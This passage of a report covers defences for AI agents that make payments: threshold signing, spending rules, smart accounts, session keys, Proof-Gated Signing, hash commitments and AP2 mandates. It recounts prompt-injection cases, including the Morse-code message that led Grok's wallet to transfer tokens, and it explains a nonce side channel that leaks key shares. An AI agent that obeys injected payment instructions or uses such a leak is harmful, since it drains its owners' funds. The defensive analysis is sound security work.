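The fast vault's server protects against some thefts. Someone who copies the agent's share but not the password cannot sign, and neither can someone who breaks into only that server. The server does not protect against misuse, because a misled agent supplies both its share and the correct password. An attacker who takes over the agent's own server would find a share and probably the password, which together are enough to empty a fast vault. In a comparison with competitors, Vultisig says such an attacker gets nothing because no signing material is there, which is true of the secure vault but not the fast vault.

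Vultisig criticises the hardware wallet maker Ledger for requiring a person to approve every payment, which is too slow for many trading agents. But Vultisig's own secure vault also has to wait for the owner's devices. A company that wants its agent to pay unattended needs a co-signer that can decide whether to sign without a person.

### Splitting the approval instead of the key

A threshold signature shows that enough members approved a message, using the same key that moves the money. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, July 2026) proposes a "dual gate" that separates approval from signing. The proposal responds to the move towards quantum-resistant signature schemes, since some of the standardised ones are very inefficient to split among several signers. Each member therefore keeps an ordinary signing key, and the threshold applies to a separate set of secrets.

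The members prepare these secrets in advance. For each future operation, they jointly generate two random numbers, *k*₁ and *k*₂, which nobody knows in full, and each member gets a share of both. An approval then has five steps:

1. Each member checks the operation against its own rules.
2. It hashes the operation to get a number *x*, multiplies its share of *k*₁ by *x* and adds its share of *k*₂.
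3. It signs the result with its ordinary key and sends it along with the two shares.
4. The program that guards the money verifies the signatures and checks the shares against fingerprints recorded during setup. It then combines the members' results into a seal, *k*₁·*x* + *k*₂.
5. The program marks this pair of numbers as used and carries out the operation.

For example, a 2-of-3 threshold scheme might use arithmetic modulo 17 with *k*₁ = 4, *k*₂ = 5 and *x* = 2. Member 1 has the shares 6 and 8 and computes 6 · 2 + 8 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17. Member 2 has the shares 8 and 11 and computes 8 · 2 + 11 = 27, which is 10 modulo 17. With the usual weights of 2 and −1, the seal is 2 · 3 − 10 = −4, which is 13 modulo 17, the same as *k*₁ · *x* + *k*₂ = 4 · 2 + 5.

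In a multisignature account, a thief who steals enough signing keys can take the money. With the dual gate, he also needs the members' unused shares, which they can keep in a different place from their keys. But members reveal their shares when they approve an operation, so if enough members with stolen keys have approved one that never went through, the thief can reuse those shares for a different operation. Porechna therefore recommends freezing any such operation as soon as someone discovers the theft.

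The seal is not a blockchain signature, so an ordinary account cannot use it. The money has to be in a smart contract that performs both checks, or under a master key in a hardware module that performs them. Preparing the numbers takes only about 12 megabytes per member for 10,000 operations among 20 members, but running the checks in a contract costs ledger fees. Porechna intends the design for rare, valuable operations such as large withdrawals, so it is a poor fit for twenty small invoices a day.

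If the agent and the service both approve the false invoice, the dual gate accepts it. Porechna points out that bribing enough members defeats the design just as it defeats threshold signing, and calls the threshold "an assumption about member independence that no authorization cryptography replaces". The assumption can also fail without a bribe if one false document misleads several members.

### When another signer helps

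Suppose each of two signers wrongly approves a harmful request with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, both approve it with probability 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01. If they run the same check on the same data, they always agree, so both approve it with probability 0.1 and the second signer does not reduce the risk of a wrong approval.

Most real pairs of signers make partly correlated errors. If each signer wrongly approves a request with probability 0.1, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both approve it with probability 0.01 + 0.09ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.055, which removes half of the second signer's benefit. A co-signer that signs every authenticated request will always approve this one, so the probability that both approve stays at 0.1.

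Adding a third signer can make the harmful request more likely to succeed. If any two of three independent signers are enough, it gets through with probability 3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, nearly three times as often as when both of two signers must agree. The extra signer keeps payments going when one machine fails, but it gives an attacker more pairs to try. Requiring all three would reduce the probability to 0.001, but then a single failure would stop every payment.

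These figures are too optimistic for an attack on an agent. Once planted text has misled the agent, it is certain to approve the request, so only the service's check can stop the attack, which succeeds with probability 0.1. The attacker can also choose a request that he expects both signers to approve, and he can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.01 chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 0.63.

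The owner can make the signers' errors more independent by giving them different information. The furniture maker's service could get the merchant's address from the company's accounting system instead of from the agent's message. A service that sees only the agent's summary of the invoice will repeat the agent's mistake, even if it runs on separate hardware and belongs to another company.

Shares that all depend on one vendor's software are not independent. Takei, in *Not Your MPC, Not Your Coin*, considers an exchange that shares a key with its wallet vendor and runs the vendor's software itself. Someone who tampers with that software can make it leak the exchange's share through the nonces. Before each signature, the altered software draws nonces until the first bit of the public commitment equals the next bit of the share. The commitments still look random to anyone watching the traffic,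 but after 256 signatures the vendor's side has all 256 bits of the share.

Takei, who works at the Japanese company Mercari, knew of no commercial product that let software from different vendors operate one wallet. An owner who buys a commercial product may therefore have three key shares on three machines that all run the same vendor's software. An attacker would then need to compromise only that software, and the attacker could be a single employee of the vendor or the author of a library it uses. A faulty update could also disable the rule check on all three machines at once.

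### Two thefts through altered requests

In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean operation known as TraderTraitor. Bybit kept the money in a multisignature account that required at least three signers, whose approvals it collected through a website called Safe{Wallet}. According to Bybit (2025), the attackers used a Safe developer's stolen credentials to get into Safe's systems and trick the signers into approving a malicious transaction. Bybit had an interest in blaming its supplier, but it says two outside forensic firms found no sign of a break-in at the exchange.

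*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how the altered website worked. When one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer, the site's code saved a copy of it, sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet, and then put the copy back. The signers therefore probably saw the expected transfer on the website. Their wallets received the substituted transaction, but in a form that was hard to read.

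The substituted transaction looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it made the account run the attackers' code, which replaced the contract containing the account's rules with one of their own. The attackers then controlled the money without needing any of the three signers.

All three signers relied on the same website, so one alteration to it misled them all. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service checking transactions against fixed policies might have prevented the theft. The service would have needed a veto, because the account accepted any transaction with enough valid signatures, no matter who submitted it. A limit on the amount would not have stopped the transaction, which transferred zero tokens, but a ban on running unknown code would have.

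Less is known about the theft from DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, in May 2024. The company's first statement, quoted in AFP's *Japan crypto exchange says lost $300 mn bitcoin in 'leak'*, mentions only "an unauthorised leak" from its wallet. According to Trend Micro's *TraderTraitor(トレイダートレイター)とは* (2024), DMM had outsourced its cryptocurrency deposits and withdrawals to the wallet company Ginco, and the attackers approached a Ginco employee on LinkedIn, posing as a recruiter.

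The Hacker News' *Bitcoin Heist* (2024) quotes a December 2024 joint statement in which US and Japanese authorities described the rest of the attack. In mid-May the attackers used stolen session cookies to impersonate the Ginco employee and get into Ginco's unencrypted communications system. Later that month they "likely used this access to manipulate a legitimate transaction request" from a DMM employee. DMM lost 4,502.9 bitcoin, then worth $308 million.

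The authorities did not explain how DMM and Ginco held the keys or who checked the request before signing. If their account is right, an employee requested a legitimate payment and the attackers changed the request before it was signed. Splitting the key would not have helped if every share holder had received the altered version. At least one holder would have needed to get the original request from the employee through a separate channel.

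### The transfer set off by a social-media post

AgentWallex, a company that sells threshold wallets for agents, claims that an agent lost $200,000 because of "a single compromised tweet". It says the agent held its own private key and that threshold signing with policy checks would have protected the money. It also denies that prompt injection was the cause, and it doesn't name the victim.

The closest documented case is a transfer on 4 May 2026 from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) puts the loss at 3 billion DRB tokens, then worth about $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives values between $150,000 and $174,000.

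The wallet came from Bankr, a service that lets people trade by posting on the social network X. Bankr gives a wallet to each X account that interacts with it, and posts from the account can control the wallet. According to the incident database, the attacker reportedly sent Grok's wallet a membership token and then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it on to Bankr's bot. The message was an instruction to transfer the tokens to the attacker, and Bankr executed it.

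If AgentWallex means this case, it has the cause wrong. Bankr blamed "a prompt-injection exploit" in a statement quoted by BeInCrypto. Grok did not hold the key either, though accounts differ about who looks after it. Bankr says that it doesn't hold the keys, but documentation from Base, the blockchain used for the transfer, says that Bankr stores and manages them for agents. Privy's *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025) says that the wallets run on Privy's wallet infrastructure.

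The key may already have been split. Privy's *User wallets* says that Privy splits each key and reassembles it only inside an enclave. If this applied to Bankr's wallets at the time, the split protected the key from theft but did not stop the transfer, because the request came from the account entitled to make it.

AgentWallex's design gives one share to the agent, one to the company's infrastructure and one to a policy engine. The misled agent would have contributed its partial signature, but the policy engine could have refused to sign, since the company's sample rules allow at most $100 per transaction and only approved recipients. A signing service that held the whole key could have applied the same rules. Bankr could also have refused. To prevent this kind of attack, its earlier software ignored instructions in Grok's replies. BeInCrypto reports that the developers dropped that safeguard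 when they rewrote the software and restored it after the theft. Bankr said about 80% of the money had been returned by then.

AgentWallex also says that its policy engine would block a large transfer "even with valid signatures from 2-of-3 key shares". The engine can do this only if it acts before the signature is complete or controls its submission, because the ledger would accept a valid signature from an ordinary account. The agent and the infrastructure hold two shares between them, which is enough to sign, so the policy engine can block a transfer only if the infrastructure enforces its decision. AgentWallex appears to run both the infrastructure and the policy engine, which also hold two shares between them, so it could sign without its customer.

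An owner who wants the policy engine's refusal to be final needs a key that cannot sign without the engine's share. A 2-of-2 key split between the agent and the policy engine would do this, but the owner would then need a separate way to recover the money if the vendor disappeared.

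## Spending rules and where they are enforced

A policy engine that can veto payments needs rules for which ones to refuse. A request may not show whether the agent has been misled, because an honest agent would send the same kind of transaction. But the engine can check the request against a list, a spending limit or a clock. These checks don't require judging intent, and they let the owner calculate in advance how much a misled agent could lose.

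### What a rule can test

Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes a signer for payment agents that makes eight checks on each request. It looks at:

- the amount
- the time of day
- the recipient's address
- the blockchain
- the method that the transaction uses
- whether the agent has made a successful payment under this policy before
- the balance that would remain
- the agent's total spending over the last day, the last week and the current month

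An agent can have several policies. AESP signs any request that passes all the checks of at least one policy, even if it fails the others, and sends the rest to the owner. By contrast, in the engine from Silence Laboratories, which makes threshold-signing software, one matching rule that denies a request overrides every rule that allows it, and a request that matches no rule fails.

AESP's first-payment check applies to the agent's first payment under a policy, not to its first payment to each supplier. If the furniture maker's agent had already paid one invoice, the check would not catch the false timber merchant's new address, but a list of permitted recipients would.

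Rules about recipients also require the signer to decode the transaction. To pay in a stablecoin, the agent calls the `transfer` function of the token's contract. The transaction's destination is the contract, and the payee's address is in the call's data. A rule that tests only the destination would treat the genuine merchant and the false one alike. Turnkey lets customers write rules about the contract, the function and patterns in that data.

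Listing the permitted functions is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because a contract may offer several ways to do the same thing. *WalletProbe* (2025), a study of 39 browser wallets and security checkers, found that 20 missed such equivalents. For example, they might warn about one function that gives someone else unlimited access to tokens but not about another with the same effect.

### The worst loss under each rule

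The owner can find the worst possible loss by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent and requests everything the rules allow. The table does this for the furniture maker's $200,000, assuming that each rule is the only one in force and that nobody notices the attack for 30 days.

| Rule | Most the attacker can take in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Only listed recipients | Nothing directly, or $200,000 if he controls a listed address |
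| At most $100 per payment | $200,000, in 2,000 payments |
| Payments only from 9 to 5 | $200,000 |
| Director approves payments above $1,000 | $200,000, in 200 payments of $1,000 |
| At most $100 per payment and ten payments an hour | $200,000, in a little over eight days |
| Balance must stay above $150,000 | $50,000, plus any money that comes in later |
| At most $500 a day | $15,000 |
| At most $5,000 in total | $5,000 |

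A $100 limit per payment doesn't cap the total loss by itself. At one payment a second, the attacker would empty the account in about 33 minutes. The limit is still useful alongside a cumulative one, because it forces the attacker to make many payments, which someone might notice.

An approval threshold has the same weakness, because an attacker can keep every payment just below it. An attacker can also send so many approval requests that the owner stops reading them. Wang gives the example of 50 requests in 30 minutes and says AESP does not yet detect this.

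A daily limit that resets at a fixed time lets an attacker spend up to twice the limit around the reset. Agentic Wallet, a wallet for the Solana blockchain, resets its daily total at midnight UTC. Its sample settings allow 10 SOL (Solana's currency) a day and require approval for payments above 0.5 SOL. An attacker could make twenty payments of 0.5 SOL just before midnight and twenty more just after, taking 20 SOL within minutes without approval. A rolling limit, which counts spending over the previous 24 hours at every request, would stop the attacker at 10 SOL.

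Ripple, a payments company with a custody product, recommends combining several limits. In its example, a wallet can send at most 10 ETH (Ethereum's currency) per transaction, 50 ETH in any 24 hours and 500 ETH in total. An attacker would need at least nine days to reach the total, taking 50 ETH immediately and 50 more every 24 hours.

The total an attacker can take also grows with the number of assets or wallets the owner has. Ripple applies limits per asset, and its customers have to set policies separately on each wallet. AESP counts each asset separately too, without converting between them. With three stablecoins and a $500 daily limit on each, the attacker can take $1,500 a day. Both systems at least block transfers of any asset for which the owner has set no limit.

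A low limit can make the agent useless. A $500 daily limit would block the timber merchant's genuine $4,200 invoice. If the furniture maker's twenty daily invoices average $1,000, it needs a limit of about $20,000 a day, and an attacker could then empty the account in ten days. A separate monthly limit for each supplier is more useful, because the company can base it on what it normally buys. The director can review payments to anyone else.

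### Keeping one count

The signer can check a $100 limit per payment by looking only at the request. To enforce a daily limit, it must keep track of earlier requests. According to Silence Laboratories' earlier documentation, the engine has no access to past data and does not support daily limits. The later version adds rules that keep running totals.

If several signers each keep their own total, the real limit can be higher than the owner intended. Suppose the furniture maker has a 2-of-3 key with one share for the agent and one for each of two policy signers, A and B, so that payments continue if A or B breaks down. Each policy signer allows $500 a day but counts only the payments it helped to sign. The agent can get A to sign $500 of payments and B to sign another $500, so the daily limit is really $1,000 and the monthly loss can reach $30,000.

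Suppose there are *m* policy signers with a limit of *C* each, and every payment needs signatures from *q* of them as well as the agent. Each dollar spent counts against the limits of *q* signers. The limits add up to *m* · *C*, so total spending cannot exceed *m* · *C*/*q*. With three policy signers, any two of which must sign, and a limit of $500 each, the attacker can spend $750 by spending $250 with each of the three pairs.

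If every policy signer has to approve every payment, *q* equals *m* and the limit stays at $500, but one broken machine stops all payments. The owner could instead give A and B limits of $250 each. The total is then still $500, but only $250 is available when one of them is down. A shared record avoids both problems as long as the signers can reach it. When they can't, they must refuse payments or risk exceeding the limit.

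The signer has to count a payment when it signs it, because the payment appears on the ledger only after someone submits it. If the signer counted only payments on the ledger, the agent could collect ten signed payments of $500, each valid on its own, and submit them together.

Even a single counter can fail if two requests arrive together. Suppose the agent has spent nothing today and asks for two payments of $400 at the same moment. If the signer checks both before recording either, both fit within the $500 limit and $800 leaves the account. AESP prevents this by checking the total and reserving the amount in one step. It never releases the reservation once a signature has left the signer, since the agent could still submit the payment. Silence Laboratories' engine saves its totals only after signing succeeds, so an owner who uses it should test how it handles simultaneous requests.

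An agent can also create sub-agents and divide its payments among them. AESP subtracts each sub-agent's spending from the parent's budget as well, so the group cannot spend more than the parent's limit.

### Smart accounts

A smart account is a blockchain account whose own contract code contains the spending rules and keeps the count of spending on the ledger. The computers that maintain the ledger run this code for every payment and reject any payment that breaks a rule. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) describes enforcement by the blockchain itself as the main advantage of such accounts, and mentions daily spending limits as an example.

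If the furniture maker's account allows $500 a day, it no longer matters that A and B count separately, because the ledger processes payments one after another and the account has a single total. The limit also holds against someone who steals enough shares to sign, as long as the stolen key can't change the account's rules.

Rules at the signer have other advantages. The signer can compare a payment with the company's private order records, which a contract on a public ledger cannot read. It can also cover several blockchains, whereas a smart account counts only what happens on its own. Three smart accounts on different blockchains, each with a $500 daily limit, together allow $1,500 a day. The signer can also cover actions that never reach a ledger, such as exporting a key. Its rules can remain secret, and the owner can change them without paying ledger fees. But the owner has to trust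 whoever runs the signer, whereas anyone can inspect a smart account's rules.

Contract code has its own risks. *Revealing the Dark Side of Smart Accounts* examines EIP-7702, a recent Ethereum feature that lets an ordinary account adopt contract code. The study searched seven blockchains for attacks involving this feature and found 924 malicious contract accounts, which had caused more than $2.3 million in losses.

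EIP-7702 also leaves the account's original key with full control. An owner can point the account to code that requires three approvals, but anyone with the original key can still move everything alone. The account's rules therefore do not limit an agent that has that key or a thief who finds an old copy of it.

### Giving the agent a weak key

Smart accounts allow a rival to the designs in which the agent holds no key. The owner can let the agent keep a complete key with very little power. BlockEden.xyz (2026) describes this session key as a temporary key pair for a limited interaction. For the furniture maker, it would work like this:

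1. The agent generates a key pair and sends the public key to the director.
2. The director registers the public key with the company's smart account. She permits stablecoin transfers to listed suppliers, up to $500 a day, for seven days.
3. The agent signs a payment with its own key and submits it.
4. The account checks the signature, the expiry date, the recipient and the day's total, and then makes the payment.
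5. After seven days the key stops working. The director can also cancel it earlier with a transaction on the ledger.

A thief who copies this key can send at most $3,500 in the seven days, and only to listed suppliers. The same limits apply to an attacker who misleads the agent without copying the key. The design makes the key less valuable, though it does not protect it particularly well. It also needs no signing company that could go out of business, refuse payments or hold a share of the key, and the agent can pay as fast as the ledger allows.

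The limits need to be as tight as the owner believes they are. BlockEden.xyz's examples include $500 per transaction, $5,000 per session and ten transactions an hour. Under these limits, a thief could take the full $5,000 in the first hour with ten $500 transactions, so a 24-hour expiry would not reduce the loss.

Keeping the key away from the agent has a different advantage, because each payment then passes through a signer that can be updated with new information. If the timber merchant reports that its email has been hacked, the director can tell the signer to hold all payments to the merchant immediately. With a session key, she has to change the permission on the ledger, and a payment that reaches the ledger before the change does will still go through. A signer also works with ordinary accounts on blockchains that have no smart accounts.

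The owner can combine a policy signer with limits enforced by the account by splitting the session key between the agent and the signer. The signer checks each payment against the company's orders, and the account enforces the $500 limit. A thief who copies only the agent's share of the key cannot sign. If he also takes over the signer, he can take only what the account allows. Someone who misleads the agent could exploit a mistake in the account's rules only if the signer also approved the payment. The combination costs more and fails if either part is down, so it makes most sense for larger sums.

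### Closing the other routes

Rules at the signer work only if the agent cannot get a signature another way. Wang states that AESP's guarantee fails if a compromised agent can call the signing function directly. To prevent this in a browser, Wang runs the rules, the budget counter and the signing code together in a separate process that accepts only payment requests. This process reads the recipient and amount from the transaction itself, not from the agent's description of it. It does not sign bare hashes or let the agent choose which derived key to use.

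The agent must not be able to reset the counter or change the rules. AESP keeps both where the agent cannot write to them, and accepts a new policy only with the owner's signature.

In Silence Laboratories' engine, each policy applies to only one key. If a key has no policy, the software skips the check by default, which the earlier documentation describes as allowing everything. So if an owner writes rules for one key and later creates another, the new key has no rules until she adds them.

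Wang wants AESP to block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions while blocking or delaying at most 5% of legitimate ones. These figures are hypotheses, and the paper proposes a way to test them.

### When the blockchain changes after the check

A payment can also comply with a rule when the signer checks it but violate the rule by the time it executes. This matters little for a plain stablecoin transfer, where the payee and amount are fixed, but more when the result depends on a contract that other people can use or change.

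Suppose the furniture maker has to pay a supplier in a different dollar stablecoin, and its agent exchanges $10,000 through an automated pool. The pool holds 1,000,000 of each coin, charges no fee, and sets the price so that the product of its two balances stays the same. The signer simulates the exchange on a copy of the ledger and finds that the company would get 9,901 coins, which is an acceptable price.

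Alqithami's survey of agents on blockchains notes that others can see a transaction before the network adds it to the ledger and can profit by inserting their own transactions. An attacker who sees this one first buys 333,333 of the second coin for $500,000, which raises its price. The simulation was accurate when it ran, but the attacker's purchase has since changed the pool, so the company's $10,000 now buys only 4,415 coins. The attacker then sells the 333,333 coins and makes about $5,565. Traders call this a sandwich attack.

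Such a change between check and execution is called state drift. *TxT* (2023) addressed the problem before payment agents were common. It identified the conditions under which a transaction has the same result as its preview, and proposed a way for users to preview a transaction before confirming it.

In ordinary wallets, an attacker can defeat transaction simulation by changing the ledger before the transaction runs. *WalletProbe* found that this worked against all ten browser extensions in its sample that simulate transactions. It calls this an inherent limitation, because a simulator cannot account for a transaction that someone else will insert later.

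A malicious contract can detect some simulations. The MetaMask and Rabby wallets simulated transactions with the fee price set to zero, so a contract could pay the user when the price was zero and take the user's money otherwise. Both wallets stopped showing simulation results for such transactions after the researchers reported the problem.

### Proof-Gated Signing

A signer cannot stop the blockchain from changing, but it can make the payment depend on the result. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, combines a signer that holds the key with a smart account that holds the money. The agent proposes a transaction or a batch of them. For the $10,000 exchange, the procedure would be:

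1. The signer runs the exchange on a copy of the ledger and records its effects. The company gives up 10,000 of one coin and gets 9,901 of the other.
2. It applies fixed rules. Money may go to an ordinary account only if the account belongs to a listed payee. No untrusted party may keep permission to take the company's tokens, and nobody may take over a contract that the company owns.
3. It checks the loss at every price within 0.5% of the current one.
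4. It writes conditions for the real transaction. The company must not give up more than 10,000 coins and must get at least 99% of the simulated amount, or about 9,802. The signer proves that any result within these conditions would also satisfy the loss rule.
5. It signs the exchange and the conditions together.
6. The smart account records its balances, makes the exchange and compares the result with the conditions. If any condition fails, the ledger cancels the whole exchange.

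In the sandwich attack, the company would get 4,415 coins, fewer than the required 9,802, so the exchange would not happen. The company would lose only the transaction fee. Because the ledger runs the exchange and the comparison as one transaction, nobody can change anything between the two.

The loss rule in steps 3 and 4 leaves out payments to listed payees. Let *V* be the value that leaves the account apart from those payments, and *L* the part of it that does not come back. With Ghosh's settings, a transaction passes only if

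L ≤ 0.03 · V + $25

and the losses in the whole session stay within $5,000. The signer uses a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas and can prove that none exist. It asks the solver for a price and a result that would break the rule.

In the worst case for the $10,000 exchange, the outgoing coins are worth 0.5% more than expected, the incoming coins are worth 0.5% less, and the company gets only 9,802 of them. The company then gives up $10,050 and gets about $9,753, a loss of $297. This is below the limit of $326.50, so the signer can sign. Ghosh acknowledges that ordinary code could find the worst case for this simple rule, but expects the solver to be useful for more complicated ones.

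Ghosh tested the system on 260 scripted scenarios with simplified contracts, covering ten versions each of 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of legitimate activity. The simulation-only defence in the table uses the same rules as Proof-Gated Signing but leaves out the conditions at execution. The allowlist permits only known contracts, functions and recipients.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Legitimate scenarios passed |
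|---|---|---|
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 of 140 (93.6%) | 117 of 120 (97.5%) |
| Simulation only | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% |

Most of the difference between Proof-Gated Signing and simulation comes from state drift, in which the attacker changes something after the check. Simulation missed all 50 of these scenarios, and the allowlist missed 40. With Proof-Gated Signing, the attacker gained nothing in any of the 50. The account cancelled 40 of the transactions. In the other ten, the attacker read the conditions in the pending transaction but found no profitable way to act within them. That result depended partly on the size of the pools and trades. In general, such an attacker can take up to about 1% of what the company should receive, because the conditions allow that much.

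Ghosh also had a Claude model review a smaller set of 120 scenarios. The model prevented 58.3% of the attacks, whether or not it saw the simulation's results. In one kind of attack, the attacker replaced a pool's code after the check. The model approved two of five such transactions when it saw only the request, and all five when it also saw a clean simulation. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an accurate simulation can make a reviewer too confident.

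The nine attacks that succeeded were all slow drains. The agent made 20 to 30 exchanges with the attacker's pool, each losing about 1.8%. The rule allows a loss of about 3%, so no single exchange broke it. The $5,000 session budget stopped the drain after the attacker had gained between $4,530 and $4,760. Without any defence, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800. The budget limits the loss from this attack but doesn't prevent it, and it resets with each session. If the furniture maker's agent began a new session every day, the limit would be $150,000 a month.

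A lower budget would restrict honest trading, because ordinary fees also count as losses. In a separate test of five sessions, each with 40 legitimate transactions, the budget ran out in three sessions. The price range also causes mistaken refusals. A $100,000 exchange that costs 2.5% is within the 3% rule at current prices, but in the worst case it loses about $3,488, which exceeds the $3,040 limit. All three legitimate scenarios the system refused were large exchanges of this kind.

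The extra checks took a median of 0.16 seconds, and each transaction needed about 41,000 more units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation. Ghosh estimates that the extra gas costs about $1 at moderate fees.

Ghosh designed both the system and the tests, so the 93.6% partly reflects which attacks he thought of and how many versions of each he included. He says it is not an estimate of how well the system would work in practice. He did measure harm by what the attacker gained, not by whether a transaction broke the system's own rules. An audit found a flaw in the first version, which counted the amount the agent meant to pay. A token's owner could therefore raise the token's transfer fee after the check and keep part of the payment. The account now checks what the payee receives. Nobody has measured how often real transactions drift in a harmful way, so it is hard to say how much an account's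 owner would gain from the system.

The proof covers only transactions made through the account's guarded function. An agent that also had the key could call the unguarded function, and a signed permission that someone uses later would bypass the check. The proof also assumes that the list of payees is correct. If the false timber merchant's address were on that list, the $4,200 would count as a proper payment, the calculated loss would be zero, and the account would ensure that the attacker received the full amount.

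## Checking that a request matches the owner's instruction

Payee lists, spending limits and simulations check a payment's details and effects, but not whether the owner asked for it. If the false timber merchant's address is on the furniture maker's list, a signer can stop the $4,200 payment only by comparing the request with what the company told its agent to do.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named the underlying problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. His example came from a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run the company's compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there, and the company kept its billing records in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

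The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Nobody stole a password or broke an access rule. The compiler was a confused deputy because it used the company's authority to carry out a customer's request. Hardy's remedy was to have the customer hand over a right to write to a particular file instead of just its name. The customer could not hand over a right he did not have.

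A signer that serves an agent is in a similar position. The false merchant has no authority to request a payment from the furniture maker, but the agent does. Text in an email gets the agent to make the request, and the signer accepts the agent's credential and signs. Hardy's compiler received the file name separately from its other instructions, so a programmer could have added a check for it. A language model receives the owner's instruction and the email without any such separation.

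The owner's instruction therefore has to be recorded somewhere the email cannot change it. The owner can commit to the exact payment in advance, sign a mandate that sets limits for a task, or have someone judge each request when it arrives.

### Committing to the exact payment

Sambrook and Sovio built a signer that accepts commitments and keeps its key in a hardware module. It works as follows:

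1. Before the agent starts, the owner computes a hash of the document that the agent should get signed. The owner registers this hash with the signer through a command that the agent cannot call.
2. The agent reads its emails and files, and asks for a signature.
3. The signer hashes the document it has received. If the result differs from the registered hash, it refuses.

The comparison takes less than a millisecond and involves no language model. Nobody can feasibly find a second document with the same hash, so the comparison works however an attacker misled the agent.

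Other fixed rules limit which tools the agent may use and how many signatures it can get in a session. The signer also marks a session as tainted when the agent fetches a web page, and the agent cannot remove the mark. Once a session is marked, a person must confirm each signature.

The study tested agents that signed documents, not payments. It combined three tasks with four attacks. Two attacks were meant to make the agent sign a different file instead of the right one, one to make it sign an extra file before the main task, and one to make it reveal a private key. Each combination was run four times on each of three models, for 144 runs without the defences and 144 with them. The attacks succeeded in 18.1% of the unprotected runs and none of the protected ones, though the 95% confidence interval for the protected rate goes up to 2.6%. With the defences on, the agents also completed all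 ten legitimate tasks they attempted.

The hash comparison stopped the attacks on documents. The attacks on the key, a quarter of the runs, failed because there was no key file to read, whereas the unprotected agent could read one from an ordinary folder. Those runs tested where the key was stored rather than how the signer checked requests. In the other runs, the tester had told the signer in advance which document was the right one, so zero successful attacks was the expected result. An owner would need to know how often they could do the same in practice.

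Sambrook and Sovio suggest that an owner could commit to a payment's amount and recipient before the agent reads an invoice. The furniture maker can do this when it orders the timber, because it has agreed a price of $4,200 and has the merchant's address on file. Committing to a hash of the whole transaction would be impractical, because the running number and the network fee are not known until the day of payment. The signer can instead read the payee, token and amount from the transaction and compare them with the registered order. If the agent requests a payment to the new address in the email, the request will not match any registered order.

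The signer also has to cross off each order once it has signed the payment, or the agent could pay it twice. The prototype holds only one commitment at a time, because an attacker could use an old commitment to get an earlier document signed instead of the current one. A company with twenty open orders needs a list of commitments, so a misled agent could still pay an order too early, but only to the right supplier and for the right amount.

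Some payments, such as an electricity bill or an order whose delivery charge depends on weight, have no exact amount to register, so the owner can only set limits.

### Signing a mandate

A mandate is a signed statement of what the owner has approved. In *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, Acharya (2025) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to buy up to three units of an item at $100 each from a named vendor before a certain date. The agent attaches the mandate to its payment request, and a contract on the blockchain checks the user's signature and each limit before releasing the money. Whatever happens to the agent, it can spend at most $300 under this mandate, and only the named vendor can receive the money. Acharya acknowledges that the agent can still act badly within those limits, and analyses the design without testing it.

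A mandate covers one task, so its limits can be much tighter than those of a spending rule, which applies to every payment until the owner changes it. The furniture maker may need a general limit of $20,000 a day, but a mandate for one delivery of oak can be limited to $4,500.

In 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a system of mandates. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two kinds. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Each can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, approving one particular purchase. According to AP2's FAQ, work on the core specification will continue at FIDO, an industry body that develops login standards.

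Suppose the furniture maker's director wants the agent to buy oak while she is away:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. They contain the limits and the agent's public key.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that a language model must not operate, shows her the drafts. She signs them and leaves.
3. The agent and the merchant put together an order, and the merchant signs it.
4. The agent writes closed mandates that contain a hash of the signed order, and signs them with its own key.
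5. The merchant checks the order against the open checkout mandate. The credential provider, which manages the company's payment methods, checks the payment against the open payment mandate. Either can refuse.

If the director is present, she needs no open mandates. She sees the finished order on the trusted surface and approves the closed mandates herself. AP2 also accepts a signature from a trusted company that supplies the agent, instead of one made with the user's own credential.

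Both closed mandates contain the same hash, so a thief cannot use the payment mandate for a different order. The agent holds a signing key when the director is away, but that key is useless without an open mandate that names it.

AP2 is weaker at preventing an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases. The agent must wait until a merchant or payment company has rejected one purchase before it tries another. The agent's own software is responsible for following this rule. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but do not have to. An attacker who controls the agent's computer can ignore the rule, so the director's limit holds reliably only if one of those companies counts the purchases made under the mandate.

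### What a valid mandate leaves out

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage. This approach is reasonable, but it means a mandate can be valid even when the decision behind it was bad.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, point out that AP2's signatures protect a transaction only after someone has signed it. The mandates do not cover the product catalogues, tool results and messages from other agents that shape the purchase before then. The study lists 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. No complete public deployment existed, so Aviv and colleagues built a test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They assumed attackers could not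 forge signatures or swap mandates.

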